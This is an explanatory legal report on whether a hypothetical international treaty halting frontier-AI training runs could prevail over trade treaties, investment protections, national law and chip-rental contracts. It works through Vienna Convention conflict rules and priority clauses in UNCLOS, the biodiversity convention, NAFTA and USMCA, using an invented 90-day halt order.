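# Whether an international agreement on frontier AI could override national law, other treaties and commercial contracts

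## Proposed agreements on frontier AI and the obligations they would meet

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and a growing number of governments have proposed that states control these systems jointly, through a treaty, an international agency or both. Some want shared testing standards and incident reports. Others want a ban on training any model above a fixed size, with inspectors to verify compliance.

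The stricter proposals can conflict with obligations that states and developers already have. States have signed trade treaties, passed statutes and guaranteed foreign investors fair treatment. Developers have signed multi-year contracts for chips and electricity that cost billions. If an international body ordered a developer to stop training a model, the developer or a state might have to breach one of these obligations to comply. Lawyers use the term "precedence" for a rule that determines which of two conflicting obligations a state or company must perform.

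No binding treaty on frontier AI had been made public as of December 2026. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap training runs or give an international body the power to stop them. Any discussion of precedence therefore has to assume a hypothetical treaty. This report calls that treaty "the agreement" and the international body it would set up or empower "the agency".

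### Treaties, parties and companies

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. This is close to the definition in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. An agreement can be a treaty whatever its title, including "convention", "protocol" or "covenant", provided the states meant to take on legal duties. A declaration in which leaders call for something is usually not a treaty.

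A state that signs a major treaty is usually not bound by it until ratification, when the state formally confirms its consent, in many countries after a vote in parliament. A state is a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. Any other state is a non-party and has no duties under the treaty unless it accepts them.

Companies are not parties at all. Suppose forty states agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size, and a developer in one of them carries on regardless. The developer has broken no treaty. The state has, if it agreed to prevent such training and let it happen. To reach the company, the state normally needs an implementing law, a national statute that turns the treaty's duties into duties of people and firms. (In some countries the courts apply certain treaties directly, without such a statute; lawyers call those treaties self-executing.)

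An international order to stop a training run consists of two orders, one from the agency to a state and one from the state to a developer. Either can fail independently of the other. For example, a state may accept the agency's decision but have no law that empowers a minister to order the developer to stop.

### Where the negotiations stand

The broadest political text so far is a declaration that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026, in the week of the UN General Assembly (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories ask companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states, more tentatively, to "explore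 creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds.

The verb in the declaration is "explore". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no threshold. The institution that the signatories have in mind would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but they do not propose giving it the power to order anyone to stop.

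Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) also lists India, Japan and South Korea as absent. Support has since grown to more than 30 countries, according to Regroup Playbook, a newsletter on international cooperation. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the text on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026), though not all of them necessarily endorse it. The next step is for experts from interested states to discuss possible international mechanisms, as Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială,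 o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported from the Norwegian government's account.

Two signatories went further in the September debate in New York. According to Regroup Playbook's summary, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI and Singapore proposed a framework convention. No draft text of either is known. The difference matters for precedence because states in a framework convention first accept general aims and a procedure, then leave the hard duties to later protocols, as they did with the 1992 climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Such a treaty would conflict with very little when it came into force. Conflicts would arise with the protocols, perhaps years later, and among the states that joined each one.

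Other ideas in the same debate were even softer. Britain suggested global principles, the UN Secretary-General suggested a risk-assessment framework, and Germany and Singapore suggested mandatory testing and incident reporting.

On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a "Paris call" on AI safety and security with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives this list, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. The developers are to plan mechanisms for interrupting their models, according to the French presidency's account in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, and it left the decision to interrupt a model to its developer.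 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is roughly the opposite of a common rule that prevails over national ones.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China separately agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but the Tribune noted that neither had defined an incident or what notice it would owe the other when one occurred.

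According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November dialogue in Shenzhen that the two countries would use it to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, and have since made public only two spoken announcements.

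On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent described a second commitment the same day, on weapons. He said in one sentence that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and in another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him. The promise about major operations is much narrower. Neither promise appears in a written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump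 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Shenzhen understanding could be binding even though it is unwritten, because states can bind themselves orally. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but it does not affect the legal force of unwritten ones. Anyone relying on the understanding would still have to show that both presidents meant to be legally bound, and to what, which looks very hard on the public record. The understanding also does not concern model training. Trump and Xi may take matters further at the G20 summit in Miami, where they were expected to meet in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump said in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of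 AI.

The main text in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. In it, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, says a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could ever show a breach. Its writer was part of a team that negotiated binding security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment. The accord uses the firmer word "will" only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

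Trump called the accord morally binding. It could not have been a treaty even with stricter wording, since six of the seven signatories are companies. It also has little bearing on precedence, because it obliges the companies to do little more than hold meetings and so gives them no ground for refusing to perform their other obligations.

### The drafts

Governments have published no draft agreement on frontier AI that would bind them, so the detailed proposals come from researchers and campaigners. Four proposals cover most of the range.

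Two of the proposed agreements come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that they mean it as an illustration.

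Under this draft each party must refrain from developing superintelligence and must prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. The working rules turn on the amount of computation in a training run, the process that sets a model's parameters. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the run in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may start, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to an appeal against excessive delay.
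- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, the ceiling is 10²³, and any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. The agency's council can grant exceptions, for medical technology or self-driving cars for instance, by a two-thirds vote.

The MIRI ceiling is a tenth of the 10²⁵ training FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The draft would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. It would also keep AI chips that could lead to superintelligence away from non-parties, which looks likely to conflict with ordinary trade treaties as soon as it took effect.

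If monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency may order a pause of a training run, or of a whole class of runs, until it judges that they can safely go on. The clause doesn't name the organ that would use this power. It could be the Director-General, who may act alone in an emergency to change the computation thresholds for 30 days. It could also be the Executive Council, whose 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten other members that are elected. The council decides all but a short list of matters by simple majority, and no member has a veto. Because the quorum is ten, six votes could be enough to keep a lower threshold in force against the wishes of both the United States and China, and it is hard to picture either country ratifying such an arrangement.

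MIRI's other version meets this objection by starting with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by those two states, with a council made up of the two. The duties are similar: limits on the scale of training, a stop to research that leads towards superintelligence, and tracking of chips so that each side can check the other. The two powers would in effect control any halt. The biggest change is for other states, since a middle power that joined would be accepting decisions on which it had no vote.

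The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is milder and would not ban models of any size. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed it in 2025 after reviewing earlier plans for international agreements. Development above a threshold of computation would need strict oversight, with audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test models in several countries, would oversee the audits. The network could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable, which is the condition in the treaty's title.

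The oldest of the four is the compute-cap treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. Its parties would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. They would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate over an international agency to enforce the ban. Until they agreed on that agency, the state where a training run took place would be responsible for stopping it.

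All four drafts bind states and rely on them to control developers, but they differ in how often they would conflict with earlier commitments. A flat cap conflicts once, when it takes effect. Because that conflict is predictable, a state can amend its statutes beforehand and a developer can write the cap into its next contract. A power to pause can create a new conflict each time it is used, because the order can arrive in the middle of a training run, after the developer has received permission, raised the money and rented the chips.

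In another model, the agency gives no orders. Regroup Playbook recommends copying the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose member states agree on common safety standards and leave national regulators to implement and enforce them. Under its proposal, countries would settle disputed economic questions, such as export controls, in bilateral deals. This model would cause fewer conflicts because the international body would never address a particular developer, but the body also could not stop one.

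### Four kinds of obligation

An agreement with real powers could meet four kinds of existing obligation, and it helps to keep apart who owes what to whom.

Other treaties are promises between states. If state A has promised state B to let B's companies operate freely in A's territory, and then promises state C to shut down certain operations, A may be unable to keep both promises. This is a conflict of obligations in the strict sense, where performing one means breaching the other. Some lawyers also count cases where performing an obligation means giving up a right that another treaty grants. For example, if a treaty permits A to export advanced chips and the AI agreement forbids it, A can comply with both by not exporting, but it gives up its right to export.

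National law binds a state and the people within its borders, without any other state having to be involved. A constitution may protect property or require a court's permission for a search, and a statute may give a regulator fewer powers than the regulator assumes. A government may therefore promise other states something that its own courts will not allow it to do.

Investment protections are also treaty promises, but they have their own heading because foreign investors can often enforce them directly. Under many investment treaties, a foreign investor that thinks a state has treated it unfairly can seek compensation through investor-state arbitration, in which a panel of arbitrators hears the claim, without persuading its home government to act. If the investor wins, the state usually has to pay compensation but can keep the measure the investor challenged.

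Commercial contracts bind the companies that sign them, and states are not usually parties. A treaty between governments does not by itself release a developer from contractual obligations such as rent. One of the MIRI drafts has a clause on contract terms that obstruct the agreement, but that clause would also need national law to bind the parties to the contract.

### A 90-day halt

The following example is invented. It is simple enough to test against each body of law in turn.

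States A and C are parties to the agreement, but State B is not. All three are parties to an earlier treaty on trade and investment. A company from B owns a developer that is training a frontier model in A. The developer rents its computing power under a five-year, $10 billion contract that is governed by English law and that it cannot cancel. Partway through the training run, the agency orders a 90-day halt and asks to inspect the training code.

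The MIRI drafts set low ceilings, so the developer could hardly have begun such a run lawfully. The example fits best with a conditional agreement, under which large runs are legal until someone with authority objects.

A is now obliged to C, its fellow party to the new treaty, to carry out the halt. A still has all its obligations to B under the earlier treaty, and B never agreed that the new treaty should change them. C is party to both treaties and so has accepted, at least between itself and A, that the new treaty may require things not foreseen in the earlier one. B may therefore complain if A obeys the agency, and C may complain if A refuses. The seriousness of B's complaint would depend on the wording of the earlier treaty, which might contain an exception for security measures wide enough to cover the halt, in which case there would be no conflict.

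The request for the code raises a separate problem because several recent trade agreements restrict a state's power to demand source code from companies of the other parties. If the earlier treaty is one of these, A could be allowed to stop the run but not to let the inspectors read the code. A's own law may also require a warrant before they can read it.

The developer's owner is an investor from B, so it can ask whether the investment chapter of the same treaty requires A to pay for the cost of the halt. Part of that cost is rent on the chips, which comes to $2 billion a year, or about $493 million for 90 days, if it is spread evenly over the five years. The owner of the chips will expect that money on time, since it signed no treaty and the developer agreed not to cancel. The developer can reduce its loss if it finds other work for the chips, such as running models it has already trained,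 because the order stops a training run but doesn't require the chips to be switched off. Whether English law would excuse any of the rent depends on the contract, and the agency has no say in it.

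## What happens by default when two treaties conflict

In the halt example, State A may be unable to keep its promises to both B and C. International law has default rules for this situation, which apply unless clauses in the treaties change them.

The claim that the AI agreement "overrides" the earlier trade treaty can mean three things. A's obligation under the trade treaty might be void and have no legal force. It might remain valid but not apply, so that A need not perform it while the conflict lasts and owes B nothing. Or it might remain valid and apply in full, so that A could still carry out the halt but would breach its obligation to B and be liable for the breach. The training run stops in all three cases, so a minister who only wants it stopped may not care which is true, but the finance ministry would, because A could owe B compensation in the third.

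Treaty law rarely makes an obligation void. Between states that have both accepted a newer treaty, the newer treaty generally overrides any incompatible parts of the older one. The older obligation stays in force towards a state that has not accepted the newer treaty, and breaking it has consequences.

### What counts as a conflict

The narrow definition of conflict, under which a state cannot perform both duties, goes back to a 1953 work by Wilfred Jenks, later head of the International Labour Organization. *Resolving Treaty Conflicts* (Borgen 2005), a law-review article, gives the example of a state that promises one partner market access as good as anyone's, then joins a regional group whose members must keep their best terms for each other. The same conflict could arise over AI chips if state A had promised to sell them to state B on the best terms it gives any state, and the AI agreement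 then obliged its parties to supply one another and refuse non-parties such as B.

Joost Pauwelyn, a specialist in trade law, argued in a 2003 book for the wider definition, which also covers a duty that conflicts with a right. He divides the rules of international law into those that command a state to act, prohibit an act, exempt the state from acting or permit it to act. For example, an exemption in an earlier treaty might let A withhold any information whose disclosure would harm its security, while the AI agreement obliges A to report every serious AI incident in detail. A can avoid breaching either treaty by filing the reports, but it then cannot use its right to withhold information.

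The choice of definition matters because the rules on conflicts apply only where there is a conflict. Under the narrow definition, A has to report, and nobody asks whether the states meant to preserve the right to withhold. The narrow definition therefore favours the stricter treaty, which would often be the AI agreement. A government that wanted to keep its exemptions would argue for the wide definition.

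Borgen defines conflict more broadly, to include any case where one treaty frustrates the purpose of another, even just by existing. That definition seems too broad to be much use here, since a serious cap on AI training would frustrate some purpose of almost any treaty meant to free up trade in computing.

### Reading the two treaties together

Before declaring a conflict, a tribunal would try to interpret the treaties so that A could comply with both. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Vienna Convention, treats this as the first step. It set up a study group in 2002 because states were developing trade, human rights and environmental law separately, with little coordination. The group's 42 conclusions, published as *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), include a principle of harmonisation, under which lawyers should as far as possible read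 several rules on one issue as a single set of compatible obligations. The Commission "took note" of the conclusions, according to a United Nations summary of its work, so they are guidance and do not bind states.

The legal basis for this kind of reading is Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which tells interpreters to take into account other rules of international law that apply between the parties. If the trade treaty allows measures necessary for public safety, A would argue that a halt ordered by an expert agency is one of them. A could add that the meaning of such terms can broaden as technology develops. In 2005, for example, a tribunal applied an 1839 treaty, which provided for transport links from Belgium to Germany, to the modernisation of a railway.

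The method is weaker against B than against C. The International Law Commission's study group considered another treaty particularly relevant when the states concerned are parties to both treaties, and B never joined the AI agreement. Whoever the parties are, interpretation can broaden a vague safety exception, but it cannot turn a flat ban on demanding source code into permission to demand it.

### The rules in Article 30

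If interpretation fails, the main provision is Article 30 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It is subject to the UN Charter's own rule of precedence. Otherwise a lawyer would work through it in this order:

- If one treaty contains a clause that makes it subject to the other, the other prevails.
- If all the parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only so far as it is compatible with the later.
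- If only some of them have joined, the same rule applies between any two states that are parties to both treaties.
- Between a state that is party to both and a state that is party to only one, the treaty they have in common governs.

The article determines which treaty governs relations between which states, but its last paragraph preserves any responsibility that a state incurs by making or applying a treaty that is incompatible with its obligations to another state. A state bound by two conflicting treaties can therefore still be responsible for breaching one of them.

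All of this applies only to successive treaties "relating to the same subject matter", which the Convention does not define. Borgen thinks two trade agreements such as GATT and NAFTA would pass any reasonable test. He is more concerned about treaties from different fields, such as trade and the environment, whose effects overlap, and he would drop the condition. A treaty on frontier AI and a treaty on trade and investment have different subjects by title, but the same subject if the test is whether both regulate the same act, here A's order to a foreign-owned developer to stop a training run.

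The condition would matter most in a dispute between two parties to both treaties. Suppose the developer's owner came from C instead of B, and C complained about the halt under the trade treaty. A would reply that C had accepted the later agreement, and C could answer that Article 30 does not apply because the subjects differ. C would have some support from the International Law Commission's study group, which found the rule favouring the later treaty strongest where both treaties belong to the same system or pursue similar aims. The group also found that the dates of treaties from different systems do not necessarily create any presumption, and that states should try to accommodate both treaties. C would still look inconsistent if it voted for the agency's powers and then objected to their use.

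Article 30 also does not specify whether the later treaty is the one adopted later or the one that entered into force later. The difference could matter if governments renegotiated a trade treaty while states were still ratifying the AI agreement.

The United States, where many frontier developers are based, has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. US courts have treated some of its provisions as authoritative because they restate customary law, which binds all states anyway. It is less clear whether the rules on successive treaties also restate customary law. Borgen cites a study by Andrea Schulz for the Hague Conference on Private International Law, which found that, where neither treaty is clearly more specific, customary law generally favours neither the earlier nor the later one. American lawyers could therefore dispute even the Convention's simplest rule on conflicts,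 that a later treaty displaces an earlier one between the same states.

### The halt order under Article 30

Assume that the trade treaty obliges A to let B's investors operate without such interruptions, that none of its exceptions covers the halt, and that the two treaties have the same subject matter.

A and C are parties to both treaties, so the AI agreement governs between them wherever the two are incompatible. A cannot refuse C's demand for a halt by citing the trade treaty. The conflicting trade obligation remains valid but does not apply between A and C. The rest of the trade treaty, including its tariffs, still does.

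A and B have only the trade treaty in common, so it governs between them as if the AI agreement did not exist. This follows from Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 adds that a non-party is bound by an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing. The number of states that have joined the AI agreement makes no difference. B could be bound without signing if limits on training became customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of consistent state practice, but states have hardly any practice of limiting training runs so far.

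A and C might instead present the AI agreement as a change to the trade treaty that applies only between them. Article 41 permits such changes if the trade treaty provides for them. It also permits them if the treaty does not prohibit them, the other parties keep their rights and carry no extra burden, and the change does not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A and C must normally also notify the other parties. They can therefore give up their own right to complain about each other's halts, but not B's. A ban on selling chips to B would fail the test if the trade treaty entitled B to buy them.

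A therefore breaches one treaty whether it carries out the halt or refuses. The study group likewise concluded that any state with incompatible obligations to different partners owes each of them performance separately and risks responsibility for a breach unless the states concerned agree otherwise. B might consent to the halt, perhaps in return for a concession elsewhere, or the agency might withdraw its order. A's easiest option may be to persuade the developer to stop voluntarily, because B would then have no order from A to complain about.

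### What A would owe

Under the general law of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission set out in articles in 2001, a state that commits a breach must end it if it is ongoing and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, compensating for losses that can be valued in money, or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

If A obeys the agency, B would claim compensation, because nobody can restore the developer's lost 90 days. An obvious starting point would be the rent of about $493 million, less whatever the developer earned by using the chips for something else. B might add lost profits if it could prove them. B would make this claim as a state, and the investor may have a separate claim under the investment chapter.

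If A refuses instead, it still owes its duty to C and must stop the run. Once the run has finished, C has little to claim. It could complain that A exposed it to a risk, but a tribunal would struggle to set compensation for that risk if no harm followed. C could also argue that restoring the earlier situation means deleting the finished model, but the agency ordered only a pause, so that case looks hard to win. Financially, A would probably do better to disobey the agency. An agreement that relied on the general law of responsibility would leave its parties with that incentive.

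Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides a further sanction. It lets other parties suspend or terminate a treaty after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A single 90-day halt is unlikely to count as a material breach of a broad trade treaty, but defying a halt order might well count as one under an agreement whose purpose is to stop dangerous training runs. However, if C responded by suspending its own limits on training, two states would be training without limits instead of one.

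### Treaties that are void or replaced

A treaty is void under Article 53 if, when states conclude it, it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The International Law Commission's study group lists the usual examples, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. A limit on AI training does not come close to that status, so B's trade treaty would not become void for conflicting with one. Article 53 is more of a constraint on the drafters of an AI agreement. If they authorised parties to attack a non-party's data centres in a way that amounted to aggression, their own treaty would be void.

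Under Article 59, an earlier treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either intend the later treaty to govern the matter or make the two so incompatible that states cannot apply both. This could happen if all the parties to a temporary cap on training moved to a permanent licensing system. Article 59 would not end the trade treaty in the example, because B has not joined the AI agreement. Even if B did join, the parties would be unlikely to want to end their whole trade treaty to stop a few training runs.

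### The more specific rule

Lawyers also rely on a principle that does not appear in Article 30, *lex specialis*, under which a specific rule takes priority over a general one. The reasoning is that the specific rule usually fits the circumstances better and is a better guide to what the states wanted. The general rule normally remains in force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life continues to apply in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.

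Supporters of an AI agreement would call it the more specific treaty because it covers training runs and the trade treaty does not. B would reply that the trade treaty's investment chapter is more specific about how a state must treat foreign investors. Both are right, and the principle that the more specific treaty prevails gives no way to choose between them.

The study group declined to rank specificity against date and left the choice to the context. It also listed reasons for keeping the general rule: the special rule might frustrate the general rule's purpose, upset the balance of rights and obligations that states had agreed, or harm third parties who benefit from the general rule. B could use all of these arguments, and could also answer more simply that it never agreed to the special rule.

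### Conflicts that no rule settles

The study group concluded that no general rule can determine which treaty A should perform. It recommended negotiation first and, if that failed, other means of settling disputes. Where the treaties belong to different systems, it advised paying special attention to the independence of whoever settles the dispute.

That advice is sensible because the forum may matter as much as the rules. In one of the few cases the group found on successive treaties, *Slivenko v. Latvia* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia could not use an earlier treaty with Russia to limit the European Convention on Human Rights. A court set up to apply one treaty is likely to start from that treaty. An investment tribunal would probably start from the trade treaty, and the agency's own tribunal, if it had one, from the AI agreement.

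Jan Klabbers, an international lawyer, accepts that the law offers little help when a state has incompatible obligations to two others. The state has to choose between them, which Klabbers (2016), in *conflicts as solutions*, calls "the principle of political decision", a phrase he borrows from a German scholar. He sees an advantage in this, since it leaves room for politics.

Klabbers's account of how the Vienna Convention was drafted explains why the drafters did not choose a firmer rule. Hersch Lauterpacht, who worked on the text for the International Law Commission, thought that a later treaty incompatible with an earlier one should be invalid. Klabbers objects that this would have given even the smallest state a veto over almost any change in the law. Lauterpacht saw the need for an exception for treaties made in the common interest, and his successors abandoned invalidity. Under Lauterpacht's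 scheme, one state with an old investment treaty might have been able to block a frontier-AI agreement unless someone decided that the agreement qualified for the exception. The United States, whose president opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, would have been unlikely to accept that it did.

States can also create treaty conflicts on purpose. Surabhi Ranganathan of Cambridge studied three cases. The United States and other countries pushed through changes to the deep-seabed mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before the convention entered into force. The United States also made immunity agreements with members of the International Criminal Court, which it had not joined, and a nuclear deal with India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A party that disliked an AI agreement could copy the India deal by signing a chip-supply treaty with a non-party and defending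 it as a way of drawing that state closer to the agreement's rules.

Ranganathan (2016), in *Response from the author*, agrees with Klabbers that whether to call such a deal a treaty conflict is partly a political choice. She uses the label mainly because the governments involved either described the situation as a conflict or denied it so vehemently that they gave the same impression. Her three cases do not show that most treaty conflicts are like this, because she selected conflicts that states had created deliberately, and all three involved the United States. A smaller state in A's position could not count on its partners to tolerate the same behaviour.

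Borgen criticizes the existing rules most strongly. In a blog post announcing his article, *Borgen on Treaty Conflicts* (2005), he wrote that states do not follow them much. The article adds that the methods states do use have worked fairly well but are based more on power than on principle. Even so, he knows of no better single rule. This seems right for the halt example, because Article 30 does not settle which promise A should keep but does prevent A from claiming that it made no promise to B.

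One of his proposals, which would be easy to adopt, is that when a state ratifies conflicting treaties, its partners ask it which obligations it intends to honour. C would do well to get that answer from A before the agency issued its first halt order, while no $10 billion contract on A's territory was at stake.

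## How priority clauses in existing treaties work

State A's partners could ask it which of two conflicting treaties it will honour, as Borgen suggests, but states can also include a priority clause in a treaty to specify which one prevails. Some of these clauses put their own treaty first, others let other treaties prevail, and a few try to do both.

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention gives effect to a clause that makes its treaty subject to another treaty, but it has no matching rule for a clause that gives its treaty priority over others. A clause of the second kind works by consent, so it applies only among the states that accepted it. In the halt example, B accepted the old trade treaty but not the AI agreement. A clause in the trade treaty making it subject to the AI agreement would therefore protect A against B, but a clause in the AI agreement giving it priority over the trade treaty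 would not.

### Replacing part of an earlier treaty

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed deep-seabed mining under an international authority. Industrial states objected to several of its terms, including compulsory transfer of mining technology and limits on production. In July 1994, a few months before the convention entered into force, the UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty that removed most of what they disliked. Under Article 2 of this 1994 Agreement, states must apply the Agreement and Part XI together as "a single instrument", and the Agreement "shall prevail" if the two are inconsistent.

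That clause would have achieved little if only the industrial states had accepted it, so Article 4 ties the two treaties together. Any state that ratifies the convention after July 1994 also consents to the 1994 Agreement, and no state can join the Agreement without also joining the convention. States that had already ratified the convention could use a simplified procedure, under which their signature became binding after a year unless they objected.

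Some of those earlier parties have never joined the 1994 agreement. Formally, they are still bound by the original Part XI, but they belong to an International Seabed Authority that operates under the 1994 rules, and its secretary-general has repeatedly invited them to remove the anomaly by joining. Judges have applied the clause without difficulty. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read the two treaties together, as Article 2 requires, when it advised on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies.

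This is probably the best precedent for an AI agreement that overrides something older, but it had two advantages. Almost every state concerned eventually consented, and nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, so the states that stayed out had no business to lose. By contrast, B's investor would already have a training run under way. The United States has ratified neither treaty, so the clause does not bind it. This is part of the background to the current dispute over mining licences.

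A framework convention on AI could easily copy the linked ratification. States that joined the convention after its first protocol on training runs could be bound by both. Linked ratification would not help with older trade treaties, because their parties include states that do not want to join the AI agreement.

### Giving way, except in serious cases

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity normally gives way to older treaties. Under Article 22, it does not affect rights and obligations under "any existing international agreement", except where exercising them would cause "serious damage or threat to biological diversity". In that case, the convention prevails between its parties. At sea, however, parties must apply the convention consistently with the law of the sea.

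No court or tribunal is known to have set another treaty aside under this exception, so it is hard to tell how serious the damage has to be. Under the convention, one party can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted that procedure. Otherwise the dispute goes to conciliation, which produces a proposal that neither party has to follow.

Article 22 of the biodiversity convention refers to "existing" agreements, so it does not expressly cover the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which dates from 1994, two years after the convention. Governments have argued for decades about how patents on genetic material fit with the convention's rules on access to genetic resources.

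An AI agreement could use the same design, taking priority over existing treaties only when complying with them would create a serious risk of losing control of an AI system. Many governments would find this easier to accept than a general claim of priority, because their trade treaties would usually apply unchanged. The clause's effect would depend heavily on who decided whether a risk was serious. If the agency decided, a halt order could include the finding that gave it priority over C's trade rights. If A decided for itself, it could avoid the halt by finding that the risk was not serious.

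### Giving way to a list of treaties

Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico applied from 1994 to 2020, gave priority to certain environmental treaties. If NAFTA conflicted with specific trade obligations in the conventions on endangered species, ozone-depleting substances and hazardous waste, those obligations prevailed "to the extent of the inconsistency". An annex added two bilateral environmental agreements, and the three governments could agree in writing to add others.

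NAFTA limited the priority it gave to listed treaties in two ways. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took priority only once it was in force for all three NAFTA countries. A government that could comply with a listed treaty by several equally effective and reasonably available means had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA.

Both limits came up in *S.D. Myers v. Canada*. In November 1995 Canada closed its border to exports of waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. S.D. Myers, an American company that treated such waste in Ohio, lost its Canadian business for about 16 months and claimed compensation under NAFTA's investment chapter. Canada relied partly on the Basel Convention, but the arbitrators noted in 2000 that the United States had not ratified it. They added that ratification would not necessarily have saved the ban, because Canada would still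 have had to choose the way of complying with Basel that was least inconsistent with NAFTA. They found that Canada had mainly wanted to protect its own waste-disposal industry, and later awarded the company about 6 million Canadian dollars.

The case shows that a listed treaty does not excuse everything a government does in its name. If A's order stopped more of the developer's work than the agency required, or applied only to foreign developers, a tribunal could use the same reasoning against A.

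USMCA, the treaty that replaced NAFTA, has a longer list and a different test. Article 1.3 names seven environmental agreements, on subjects from wetlands to whaling. USMCA does not prevent a government from taking a measure to comply with its own obligations under one of them, provided that the measure's main purpose is not to impose a "disguised restriction on trade". The complaining state need not be a party to the listed agreement. The whaling convention is on the list even though Canada left it in 1982.

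For the halt order, this is much better than the Basel condition. If A and B's trade treaty had a clause like Article 1.3 that listed the AI agreement, A could rely on that clause against B even if B had not joined the agreement. No tribunal is known to have tested Article 1.3, so it is unclear how closely arbitrators would examine a government's motives.

The article does not depend on USMCA's joint review, which was due on 1 July 2026. If all three governments confirm they want to continue, a new 16-year term begins. If any of them declines, they review the treaty every year, and it still runs until 2036 unless a government withdraws on six months' notice. The list changes only if all three agree to amend it.

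### Keeping whichever rule favours the investor

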